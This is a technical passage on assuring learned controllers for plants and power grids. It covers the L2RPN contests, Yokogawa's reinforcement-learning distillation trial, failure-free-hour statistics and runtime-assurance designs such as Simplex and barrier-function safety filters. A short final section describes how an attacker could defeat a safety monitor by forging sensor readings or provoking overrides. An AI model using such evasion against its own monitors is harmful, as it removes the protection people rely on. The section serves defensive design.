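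Whether to allow the command is a separate decision. The vessel's model also permits disturbances of up to 0.05 bar a second, and if they all raised the pressure, it would reach 8.16 bar. A rule based on the most likely outcome would allow the command, while a rule based on the worst case would block it. Even with a more accurate twin, engineers would have to choose between these rules by considering the consequences of exceeding 8 bar and of refusing the command.

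Belter and Głąbowski draw the same distinction for communication networks. A digital twin might correctly predict that switching off a radio mast at night will slow only a few phones, but the action is still dangerous if the twin leaves out a substation that depends on the mast.

### Power-grid contests

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of contests in which software operates a simulated grid. The software mostly switches lines and rearranges connections inside substations to route power around overloaded lines. The first contest, in 2019, used a grid of 14 substations. According to *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025), which combines a language model with reinforcement learning for such tasks, the organisers added an opponent in 2020 that disconnected heavily loaded lines at random. By 2022 the grid had 118 substations and allowed more than 70,000 different switching actions.

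*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports on the 2021 contest, which had 100 participants. Each entry ran the grid for 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps, while an opponent cut a line about once a day. An entry could simulate an action on the current grid before taking it, as with a digital twin, but it could not know future demand, generation or attacks. The winner explored sequences of up to four actions and simulated the most promising. Even so, the two best entries each avoided a blackout in only 16 of the 24 weeks.

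The entries also had to warn an imaginary operator when they expected to fail. A warning counted only if it came between ten minutes and an hour before the blackout, which the organisers considered early enough to act on and late enough to be useful. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. Marot and colleagues concluded that neither was trustworthy enough yet.

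A further experiment suggests that better controllers are harder to supervise. The researchers attached a simple alarm, triggered by overloads after the loss of a line, to two other programs. The alarm gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios with a program that took no action, but in only 10 with one that simulated and chose corrective actions. When the researchers extended the alarm to predict the effect of losing a line, the figures rose to 21 and 13. The more capable program had already dealt with the obvious problems, so its remaining failures were harder to foresee.

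The eight blackouts in 24 weeks are useful for comparing entries and finding weaknesses. They are not an estimate of how often such software would black out a real grid, because the opponent caused problems far more often than ordinary weather and wear would.

Researchers still use the contest's simulator. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) traces the winning methods from 2019's neural network, trained partly by imitation, to 2022's search through possible action sequences, and develops a successor to the 2022 method. Its tests use 1,004 four-week scenarios, a tenth of which were held back from training. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control in Power Grids* (2026) reviews other approaches, including one that splits the decision into whether, where and how to intervene.

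*A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026) changed only how the software represented the grid, keeping the training method, training budget and available actions the same. The simulated grid survived longer with a compact map of the substations than with more detailed physical and electrical representations. This is a good reason to repeat tests even after a design change that might look harmless. Both this comparison and the successor to the 2022 winner use the original 14-substation grid, so neither shows that the methods would work on a national one.

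### Yokogawa's learned controller

Testing in process plants has gone beyond simulation. In early 2022, the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller run part of a working plant for 35 days (840 hours). The controller managed a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, to produce butadiene for synthetic rubber. It set two valves to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Operators had been adjusting these valves by hand because the plant's conventional automation could not cope with changes in the weather.

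Yokogawa (2022) reports that the controller first learned in a simulator built from the plant's design information. Engineers then checked it against past operating data, including how it would have responded when problems occurred. They also checked it against live data, asking experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, which includes interviews from the plant, adds that operators entered the controller's valve settings by hand before it controlled the valves directly. This manual stage goes beyond shadow mode because the controller's choices affect the column, though a person can still refuse each one. Preparing for 35 days of autonomous control took about 17 months.

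The companies kept the existing safeguards, including emergency shutdown, fire protection systems and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. They also planned how to respond if the controller malfunctioned, and staff could stop it and return to normal control. During the 35 days, operators phoned one of the engineers several times to ask whether to stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

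After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for about a year. ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the JSR business, formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable operation through outside temperature changes of about 40°C, with steam use and carbon dioxide emissions 40% lower than under manual control. These are the companies' own figures, and they measure efficiency rather than safety. The announcement reports that "no problems were observed" but does not report how often an interlock acted or an operator intervened.

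Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated controllers of the same type were running acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. After training and evaluating the controllers in a simulator, the companies introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. According to Yokogawa's initial figures, the plant used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gas) and about 5% less electricity, and needed fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

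AI control of plants began as a trial and is becoming a standard product. In *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), Yokogawa announced a version of its main plant control system that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026. In the interviews from the butadiene plant, a member of staff put the reliability of AI controllers at 100%.

### What 840 hours can show

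Suppose a controller fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ times per hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without a failure is:

*e^(−λn)*

A low failure rate makes a clean record likely, and a high one makes it unlikely. To find the 95% upper bound, engineers look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

*e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n*

After 840 hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 840, or about 3.6 failures per 1,000 hours. The controller may be far safer than that, but if it failed that often, about once every 12 days, one 35-day trial in 20 would still be failure-free. To lower the bound to one failure per million hours, the controller would have to run for 3 million hours, or 342 years, without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

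Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, works out what this means for the SILs. The table uses the least strict failure rate at each level and 95% confidence, and also gives the hours in years.

| SIL | Failure-free hours for a function in continuous use | The same in years | Failure-free demands for a function used on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 34 | 30 |
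| 2 | 3 million | 342 | 300 |
| 3 | 30 million | 3,420 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 300 million | 34,200 | 30,000 |

The last column is more encouraging because engineers can create 300 demands on a shutdown function in days or weeks, but they cannot create 342 years of ordinary operation. A simple shutdown function is therefore far easier to test statistically than the learned controller it protects against. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends this kind of testing at SIL 4, while recognising that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

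The SIL 3 rating of the steam vessel's safety function assumed that the learned controller would cause one dangerous demand a year. A record of 840 hours without such a demand would rule out only rates above about 31 a year. An owner who designed for that rate would need a SIL 4 safety function. A year without a dangerous demand would lower the bound to three a year, and three years would lower it to one.

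Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approach the same evidence from another direction. They ask how long a program will keep working if an observer knows nothing about it except that it has run for *n* hours without failing. On their assumptions:

*chance of a further t hours without failure = n ÷ (n + t)*

After 840 hours without a failure, a controller has a 50% chance of running another 840 hours without one, but only a 9% chance of running a further year. Few engineers would accept such a pessimistic forecast for a controller that had already passed months of checks. But to reject it they have to rely on those checks, so they need to establish how much confidence the checks justify.

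### When the bound applies

The calculation assumes that future conditions will be like past ones. The butadiene trial ran from 17 January to 21 February, so its 840 hours included no summer. The longer trial did include one, but a year has only one summer and perhaps no exceptional storm. Ladkin illustrates how small a difference can matter with the example of software that has a maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on, and the software then stops performing its normal function. If that combination never occurred in the recorded history but occasionally occurs in a new plant, the software will fail there despite its failure-free record.

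Every failure must also be recorded, which a plant's safeguards can make difficult. If the learned controller sends a dangerous command and an interlock blocks it, the controller has failed, but the column keeps running, the product is fine, and a count of accidents would miss the event. For the bound to apply to the controller, the plant would need to log every command that an interlock blocked or an operator overrode, and someone would have to decide which of those commands would have been dangerous.

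Assuming a constant failure rate is another simplification. A program that slowly fills its memory might run perfectly for 1,000 hours and crash in the next one. Ladkin notes that protection functions often fit the assumption well, because they return to the same starting state after each use. A distillation column doesn't reset like this, and its present state depends on what happened hours ago. 840 consecutive hours therefore provide much less independent evidence than 840 separate one-hour trials.

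Failure-free hours can also mislead when software has a hidden dependence on its surroundings. Ladkin describes software whose developers had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS and assured assessors that it did not use GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. No number of failure-free hours without jamming would have revealed the dependence.

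Finally, the failure-free hours must come from the controller now in use. Yokogawa's accounts of the butadiene plant are hard to reconcile on this point. Its 2023 announcement says that the same model could stay in use after modifications during the maintenance shutdown, but its later account says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after a shutdown. If the new version replaced the one from the 35-day trial, the 840 hours are evidence about the earlier version. Plant staff also described building another model, which would start with no failure-free hours.

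### Many identical units

A company could run many copies of a controller at once instead of running one for centuries. If 342 identical controllers each ran for a year without failing, they would accumulate about 3 million failure-free hours. This could work for mass-produced equipment, such as the electronics in solar plants, as long as the copies run the same software in similar conditions.

Testing cannot show that a system meets the most demanding reliability requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, a level typical of aircraft control. One unit would run for over a million years on average before failing, and a test of 10,000 units would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

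Process plants usually have less extreme reliability targets, but there are few copies of each system to test. The controllers at the butadiene plant and at Fadhili use the same learning method on different equipment, so an hour of operation at one can't be counted as an hour of testing for the other.

Copies can also fail together. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. A fault in software shared by many switches spread disruption across AT&T's long-distance network that day. The average record of one switch had given little indication of how the whole network could fail.

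Using different designs instead of identical ones helps less than it would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a situation in which one program fails is probably a hard one, so another program is more likely to fail in it too. In the 2021 grid contest, for example, the two best entries each failed in eight of the 24 weeks. Seven of those weeks were the same for both, compared with about three expected if the failures had been independent. Both teams had built on actions learned by a previous winner, which may explain part of the overlap.

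### Accelerated simulation and rare-event sampling

A simulator can run much faster than the plant. Butler and Finelli calculated how much this might shorten testing, assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second. For their billion-mission target, a system that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, one that receives an input every hour would need 32 years, and one that receives an input every day would need 16 months. They warned that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, which would reduce the time saved.

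Computing power is a smaller obstacle today, especially for process plants. If a simulator runs 1,000 times faster than the vessel, and the owner rents 100 computers, 3 million simulated hours take 30 hours. The harder problem is that the resulting bound applies to the simulated vessel. For the real one:

*total failure rate = rate from situations the simulator reproduces + rate from situations it does not*

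More simulation can reduce uncertainty only about the first term. If the liquid in the real vessel generates its own heat and the simulator leaves this out, a billion simulated hours will contain no failure from that cause. Statistical evidence about the second term comes only from running the real plant, and 840 hours of operation still leave an upper bound of 3.6 failures per 1,000 hours.

Rare-event sampling makes better use of the simulator by spending little time on uneventful hours. Suppose a dangerous steam surge happens once in 10,000 hours. Engineers could start 3,000 simulations at the beginning of a surge, varying its size and the vessel's pressure as they vary in practice. If the controller handles them all, its chance of failing in a surge is below about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. The bound on failures caused by surges is then:

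*1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million per hour*

If each simulation covers a minute, this takes 50 simulated hours, whereas ordinary simulation would need 30 million. The saving depends on knowing how often surges happen. If the true figure is once in 1,000 hours, the bound is ten times too low. The engineers also have to add up the results for every kind of dangerous event, and the total leaves out any kind they didn't list.

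These techniques are still worth using because they can find faults with little effort and provide strong evidence about hazards that engineers understand well. They are weakest on the unfamiliar situations that a learned controller is most likely to mishandle.

### Evidence from before the test

Engineers usually have some evidence about a controller before they test it, such as a proof, a careful development process or experience with similar products. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test results, but Littlewood and Strigini found that doing so adds less than one might expect. To claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000, an observer essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins.

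Past success with a development method is modest evidence that the next product built with it will succeed. If an observer starts with no opinion and the method has produced *n* successes in *n* projects, the expected chance of success next time is *(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)*. After ten successes this is 11 in 12, which leaves a substantial chance, 1 in 12, that the next product falls short. The formula also assumes that the projects are alike, and there is no agreed measure of how similar a gas plant is to a distillation column.

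Repairing faults during testing brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini followed a command and control system through 130 failures and repairs. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. They also warned that a repair can introduce a new and perhaps worse fault.

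Proofs are stronger prior evidence now than in 1993, when Littlewood and Strigini thought that no real software problem was small and well understood enough for a proof to give practically complete assurance. Language models can now write checked proofs, but the vessel's chemistry would still have to be tested. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini's look back after 20 years, again described how each form of argument had run into limits as requirements became stricter.

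Other researchers think this pessimism can go too far. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. In such cases, a company that merely follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. The figures for functions used on demand support this view, since many plants could run 300 or even 3,000 test demands.

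Bishop questions whether safety requires proof of a tiny failure rate. He proposes estimating an upper limit on the number of failures and accidents instead, taking into account fault repairs and measures that stop failures from causing accidents. Suppose a program contains ten faults, engineers correctly repair each one after the first failure it causes, and one failure in 100 causes an accident. The program can then fail at most ten times, and the expected number of accidents is at most 0.1, however long it runs.

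This argument applies better to ordinary software than to a learned controller, because retraining the controller to correct one fault may introduce another. The part about preventing accidents applies more easily to learned controllers. At the butadiene plant, the interlocks and shutdown systems did not depend on anyone having found every fault in the controller.

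## Runtime assurance: overriding unsafe commands

Runtime assurance extends the principle behind the butadiene plant's interlocks to every command a learned controller gives. A small program checks each proposed command, and if the command could cause harm, the program changes it or hands control to a simpler controller. Engineers then have to prove that the check and the simpler controller are safe, but they don't have to prove that the learned controller is. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) adds that engineers need not repeat the proof when they change the learned controller.

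The method has saved lives in aviation. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in an F-16 fighter during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same arrangement works when the unreliable controller is a neural network instead of a person.

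### The Simplex architecture

A common design for runtime assurance, the Simplex architecture, has four parts:

- The advanced controller does the everyday work. It may be a neural network, an AI agent or a person.
- The backup controller is simple enough to verify, even if it wastes energy or stops production.
- The monitor predicts where each proposed command would take the plant.
- The switch follows a fixed rule to send one controller's command to the plant.

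The rule depends on the recoverable set, the states from which the backup controller can still keep the plant within its safety limits. The plant can leave this set before it breaks any limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time.

In each control cycle:

1. The monitor receives the plant's current state *x* and the advanced controller's proposed command *u*.
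2. Using a model of the plant, *F*, it predicts the next state, *F(x, u)*.
3. If *F(x, u)* is in the recoverable set *R*, the switch passes the command to the plant.
4. If *F(x, u)* is outside *R*, the switch sends the backup controller's command instead.

This is enough to keep the plant safe if it starts in *R* and the model is right. The monitor accepts only commands that keep the plant in *R*, and backup commands do so by the definition of the set, so the plant never leaves *R*, whatever the advanced controller proposes. If disturbances make the next state uncertain, every possible next state has to be in *R*.

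Engineers can calculate *R* beforehand and store it, which makes each check fast, but this becomes impractical for plants with many variables. The monitor can instead simulate the backup controller from the predicted state. It accepts the command if the simulated plant stays within its limits and ends in a small set of states known to be safe, such as a vehicle at rest. The simulation takes more computing time during operation, and its predictions get less accurate the further ahead it runs.

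With such a check in place, even the backup controller does not have to be proven safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, used this approach with neural networks to prevent collisions within groups of F-16s, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the approach can work because the system can follow the last plan that passed the check if the backup controller fails to find a new safe one.

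### Handing control back

In early versions of Simplex, the advanced controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it. This is cautious, but one bad command at night could idle a plant until morning. Returning control as soon as the danger passes can make the two controllers alternate every few seconds. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a compromise in which the advanced controller resumes only when the system is safe and stable.

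Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, state the minimum condition for an automatic return:

*control may return in state x only if no command the advanced controller could give in x would trigger the backup*

They then make the condition stricter in one of two ways. The monitor can simulate the advanced controller for several steps and return control only if none of those steps would trigger the backup. Or it can wait until the plant is some distance from the switching boundary.

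Their simulated rover used the distance rule. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, it needed 0.2 m to stop, and it had to stop at least 0.2 m from any obstacle. Another 0.01 m allowed for gaps between its sensors. At that speed, the backup controller therefore took over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The neural network regained control only when every obstacle was at least 0.81 m away, which left room for five more steps at full speed.

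### A tank with a slow valve

Suppose a water tank overflows at 10 m, and a learned controller operates the inlet valve. With the valve fully open and nothing flowing out, the level rises by 0.05 m per second. The backup controller closes the valve. The monitor checks the level once a second, its command takes half a second to cross the network, and the valve takes four seconds to close.

In the worst case, the level reaches the switching threshold just after a check, so the monitor does not respond for another second. If the water keeps rising at the full rate until the valve has closed, the highest safe threshold is:

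*threshold = overflow level − fastest rise × (check interval + network delay + closing time)*

*10 − 0.05 × (1 + 0.5 + 4) = 9.725 m*

The recoverable set gives the same figure. Once the monitor issues its command, the level can still rise for 4.5 seconds, so the backup controller can keep the tank safe if the level is no higher than 9.775 m at that point. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), which extends the design to groups of controllers, describes a common way to set the threshold, which is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the state could move in one time step. Here that distance is 0.05 m, so the threshold is again 9.725 m.

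A longer delay reduces the range of levels in which the learned controller can work:

| Delay before the valve starts to close | Override must begin by | Range lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 9.725 m | 0.275 m |
| 5 seconds | 9.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 20 seconds, for example while an operator approves the override | 8.75 m | 1.25 m |
| 60 seconds | 6.75 m | 3.25 m |
| 195 seconds | 0 m | The whole tank |

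Each extra second of delay reduces the usable height of the tank by 5 cm. The table uses the longest delay the network might cause, so if a connection is usually fast but occasionally takes five seconds, half a metre of the tank is unusable all the time. This is the earlier time budget expressed as height. If the owner cannot shorten the delay, the tank has to run less full.

Better information can recover some of the range. If engineers could show that the flow falls steadily as the valve closes, the level would rise by only 0.1 m in those four seconds instead of 0.2 m, and the threshold could be 9.825 m. They would have to measure the flow, because some valves cut off most of it only near the end of their travel. The monitor could also account for the inflow. With the valve a fifth open and the level rising by 0.01 m per second, the override threshold could rise to 9.945 m, as long as the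 monitor rejected any command to open the valve further.

The owner might use the rover's margin of five steps to decide when to hand control back. The learned controller would then resume when the water is at 9.475 m, because from there the water would take five seconds to reach the threshold again, even at the full rate.

### Filters that alter a command as little as possible

A safety filter replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. If the learned controller commands slightly too much water, the filter reduces the flow to a safe level instead of closing the valve completely. Many filters use a control barrier function, which resembles the barrier certificate used in offline proofs but has the opposite sign, so positive values indicate safe states.

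Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, describe the plant by an equation for how fast its state changes:

*ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u*

The filter then requires the command to satisfy this constraint:

*∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0*

At each step it solves a small optimisation problem:

*choose the u in U that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², subject to the constraint*

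| Symbol | Meaning | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | State of the plant | Water level |
| *ẋ* | Rate at which the state changes | Speed at which the level rises |
| *u* | Command sent to the plant | Inflow, as metres of level per second |
| *u_des* | Command the learned controller proposes | The inflow it asks for |
| *U* | Commands the equipment can carry out | 0 to 0.05 |
| *f(x)* | Change that happens without any command | 0 if nothing flows out |
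| *g(x)* | Effect of the command on the state | 1 |
| *h(x)* | Barrier function: zero or more in safe states, negative elsewhere | 9.725 − *x* |
| *∇h(x)* | Gradient of *h*, meaning how *h* changes with the state | −1 |
| *α* | Increasing function, with *α(0) = 0*, that sets how quickly the plant may approach the boundary | 0.1 × *h* |
| *‖ ‖* | Size of the difference between two commands | Difference between two inflows |

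For the tank, the constraint reduces to:

*u ≤ 0.1 × (9.725 − x)*

At 9 m, this permits an inflow of 0.0725, which is more than the valve can supply, so the filter changes nothing. It begins to limit a fully open valve at 9.225 m. At 9.525 m it allows at most 0.02, so it reduces a command of 0.04 from the learned controller to 0.02 and passes a command of 0.01 unchanged. The limit reaches zero at 9.725 m, which leaves the last 27.5 cm of the tank in reserve for delays.

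Raising *α* from 0.1 to 0.5 would mean the filter did not act until the water reached 9.625 m, but it would then have to reduce the inflow twice as fast as this valve can close. The water would overshoot the boundary and use up some of the reserve. *α* therefore has to suit the equipment as well as the owner's wish for a full tank.

The optimisation must also have a solution. If the barrier function allows states from which no available command is safe, the system will eventually reach one, and the filter will have no safe command to issue. Hobbs and colleagues say the main difficulty of the method is finding a large enough set of states without this problem.

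### Comparing three methods

A prediction-based filter plans several steps ahead. At each step, it looks for a plan that begins with a command close to the proposed one, stays within the limits and ends in a set known to be safe. It applies the first command and then plans again.

| Method | Calculation at each step | Effect on the learned controller | Model it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex switching | Look-up in a stored set, or one simulation of the backup controller | No restriction until the boundary, then complete replacement | A prediction of the next state, and a recoverable set for the backup controller |
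| Barrier-function filter | A small optimisation, or sometimes a formula | Gradual restriction near the boundary; a poor barrier function may also exclude safe states | Equations for the plant's rate of change, and a barrier function |
| Prediction-based filter | An optimisation over a whole plan, usually the slowest | Can allow operation near the limit if a safe plan exists; allowances for error reduce this | A model accurate over the whole plan, and a safe set for the plan to end in |

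Switching and barrier-function filtering can be almost equally cautious. Hobbs and colleagues compared them on a simulated object accelerating toward an obstacle. Both allowed a similar range of positions and speeds, though the filters were slightly more conservative.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues at Bosch, 2025) presents a filter designed to combine an easily computed safe set with the gradual action of a barrier function. The researchers constructed the barrier function directly from the shape of the set. On an electric motor, the filter took at most 28.04 microseconds, well within the 150 available at each step. The method applies to plants whose equations are linear or nearly linear, so it suits a motor better than a chemical reaction.

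The program that solves the optimisation needs assurance too. Mestres and colleagues point out that certifying such a program for an aircraft means covering every flight situation, and that the program may fail to finish in time or make numerical errors. They derived formulas that give the answer directly once the constraints currently limiting the command have been identified. The full optimisation runs only when this set of constraints changes. With ten constraints there could be 1,024 such sets, so trying them all at every step would save little.

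A plant can also use more than one method. Zheng and colleagues suggest correcting individual commands when a violation is local, and switching to the backup controller when the assumptions behind the filter fail. For the tank, a barrier-function filter could handle ordinary excesses, with a simple switch to the backup controller at 9.725 m as a fallback. The switch needs no optimisation, so it would still work if the filter's program crashed.

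### Experiments on power grids

In *Power System CBFs*, Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) tested a barrier-function filter on two standard simulated grids. At each step, the filter had 20 milliseconds to adjust the generators' set points to keep frequency within 0.5 Hz of normal and voltage within 5% of normal. It supervised conventional controls, but they designed it to work with a learned controller too.

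| Event | Without the filter | With the filter | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 generators; load rises 5% | Voltage leaves its range | Voltage and frequency stay in range | 1.6 ms | 26 ms |
| 4 generators; one disconnects | Frequency leaves its range | Frequency still leaves its range, by about a quarter less | 0.5 ms | 1.5 ms |
| 10 generators; one disconnects | Frequency stays in range | No action needed | 0.1 ms | 0.6 ms |
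| 10 generators; load rises 15% | Voltage falls to about 84% | Voltage falls to about 92% | 7.3 ms | 38 ms |
| 10 generators; load rises 20% | Voltage collapses after 2.6 seconds | No collapse, but voltage falls to about 91% | 15 ms | 87 ms |

The filter helped in all four cases that needed it, but it kept the grid within its limits in only one. In the other three, the generators could not change their output enough. Preventing a collapse is still valuable, though it is weaker than the guarantee the mathematics seems to provide.

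The average times fit within the 20 milliseconds, but the longest did not in three of the five events, and the delays came when conditions were changing most. Most of the time went on calculating the coefficients of the constraint, while solving the optimisation took about 0.3 milliseconds on average in the most severe event. The researchers consider this acceptable for supervision with flexible deadlines, but a controller with strict deadlines would need faster code or a rule for holding the previous command. Grid size is a bigger obstacle, because preparing the equations took minutes for the ten-generator grid and did not finish in a practical time for a grid with 140 connection points.

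*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested learned controllers on the simulator used in the L2RPN contests. A shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead and rejected it if a line would overload. After a forced line outage on a small grid, a learned controller without the shield lasted an average of 50 out of 200 steps, while one with the shield lasted 158, with about 24 rejections per run. A third controller, which chose from a restricted set of higher-level actions, lasted all 200 steps with the shield and averaged one rejection every four runs.

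These results support choosing a controller that seldom needs correction, but not Malik's claim that the shield enforces safety regardless of the controller. Even with the shield, the learned controller's peak line loading still averaged 114% of the limit. The shield replaced each rejected action with no action, which does not relieve a line that an outage has already overloaded. On a much larger grid, every version lasted the full 200 steps, including the one with no shield. The paper also gives inconsistent numbers of test runs and contains a placeholder note about its figures, so its exact results deserve caution.

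### Learning behind a filter

Phan and colleagues ran their rover from 10,000 starting positions, and the backup controller had to take over in 456 of them, or about 5%. While it was in control, the system used the neural network's rejected commands to retrain it. The researchers then tested the network without any backup from 1,000 starting positions:

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After about 71,000 updates |
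|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Gave a command that would have triggered the backup | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

Retraining during use would be hard to reconcile with TR 5469, but a plant owner could record the rejected commands and use them to train the next version offline.

How training treats rejected commands strongly affects how safely a network acts without the filter. In another experiment, Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pendulum. Some learned only from the safe commands that replaced the rejected ones, and when tested without the filter, they gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs. Networks that were penalized for each rejected command gave none. *CBF-RL* (2025) found a similar problem in a navigation task, where a network trained only behind a filter did much worse without it, because the filter had hidden the network's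 mistakes from the training process.

A filter can also keep a controller safe while the controller does little useful work. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) tested a version of the CBF-RL method with three agents and four obstacles. With the filter on, the agents reached only 0 to 13% of their goals. Buyers of a filtered controller should therefore ask for its success and override rates as well as the number of accidents.

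### Shared sensors and wrong models

As on the steam vessel, one stuck sensor can give both the learned controller and the monitor a false reading if they share it, so the monitor should have its own sensor, preferably of a different type. The monitor can also compare the level reading with the measured flow in and out. At the full rate, a stuck reading would be wrong by 0.1 m after two seconds. If the monitor allows a difference of up to 0.1 m before treating the sensor as faulty, the switching threshold must drop by the same amount, to 9.625 m.

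The response to a detected fault depends on who or what is left in control. Auto GCAS does not act if a system it relies on has failed, because faulty data might make it roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. That is reasonable when a conscious pilot is on board. In an unattended plant, switching off the monitor would leave the learned controller unsupervised, so it is safer for the backup controller to close the valve, which it can do without knowing the level.

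An error in the plant model can cause the monitor to fail in a similar way. Suppose someone adds a pump that can raise the level by 0.08 m per second, but nobody updates the monitor. An override at 9.725 m would then let the water reach 10.165 m. The correct threshold would be 9.56 m. A wider allowance for uncertainty would help, but it would further reduce the usable range. The monitor can also check the assumed maximum rate by measuring how fast the level rises. If the rate exceeds 0.05 m per second, the monitor can close the valve at once, which would still be early enough if the level is below 9.56 m.

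Choosing the allowance is harder on a grid. Albustami and colleagues at first described disturbances by limits on how fast the load could change, but these limits permitted swings about 10,000 times larger than any realistic one. The researchers therefore proved safety only for loads within 1% of a forecast, in two mild cases where the load rose by 2%. One proof took about eight minutes to cover two and a half seconds of operation. A filter that relies on such a proof needs an alarm for when the load leaves that 1% range.

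Some dangers have no measurable sign that a monitor could use. Zheng and colleagues note that a safety property may depend on hidden physical conditions or on future behaviour, or may take too long to evaluate. For example, a monitor that measures only the level in the tank cannot detect corrosion inside the tank's wall, so inspections have to cover that hazard.

### Too many overrides

Frequent overrides wear out valves, interrupt production and give operators a reason to switch the monitor off. The designers of Auto GCAS took this seriously enough to rank "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions in their requirements. They asked pilots to fly toward the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, then used the results to set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash. One pilot thought that a single unnecessary pull-up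 would probably make pilots turn the system off.

Overriding commands only at the last moment works well for an aircraft with an alert pilot, who will normally act first. It works less well for a learned controller, which may repeatedly push against the boundary. Engineers can widen the gap between the thresholds for taking over and handing back control, or choose a gentler *α*. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) observes that most filters still either pass a command unchanged or intervene, and that researchers have paid little attention to how filters intervene.

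An early correction may prevent several later ones. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) proposes a filter that estimates how much it will have to change future commands. The filter may adjust a command that is still safe if this reduces the total correction. The estimate comes from a learned function, but the original barrier constraint still applies, so a bad estimate should reduce efficiency without compromising safety.

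Frequent overrides also require a more reliable monitor, just as extra demands required a more reliable safety function on the steam vessel. If the learned tank controller had to be overridden every day, a monitor that failed once in 1,000 demands would let the tank overflow about once every three years. A rising number of overrides is therefore a reason to fix the controller, even if the monitor has caught every unsafe command.

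### Attacks on the monitor

An attacker who can change the monitor's threshold, forge its readings or stop its program can remove the protection without altering the learned controller. The monitor should therefore run on its own computer, with its own wiring to the sensor and valve where possible, and accept changes only from someone on site. Hobbs and colleagues describe two simple software checks. One rejects readings outside a reasonable range, and the other detects when a component stops sending its regular "heartbeat" signal. The valve could close automatically if the heartbeat from the tank's monitor stops.

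These checks would catch a crash or a crude forgery, but a careful attacker could evade them by sending plausible readings. Li and colleagues write that safety guarantees rely in part on assumptions about which faults and forms of tampering can occur. For example, a guarantee that assumes at most one false sensor does not cover an attacker who controls two.

An attacker might also provoke overrides. For example, they could forge a high water-level reading to keep the tank's valve closed and cut off water to whatever the tank feeds. Making the monitor act sooner would make this attack easier. The best defence is a backup action that the site can tolerate for hours, such as a low fixed inflow that matches the minimum outflow, together with a way for staff to check the level independently.

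### Systems with no safe off-state

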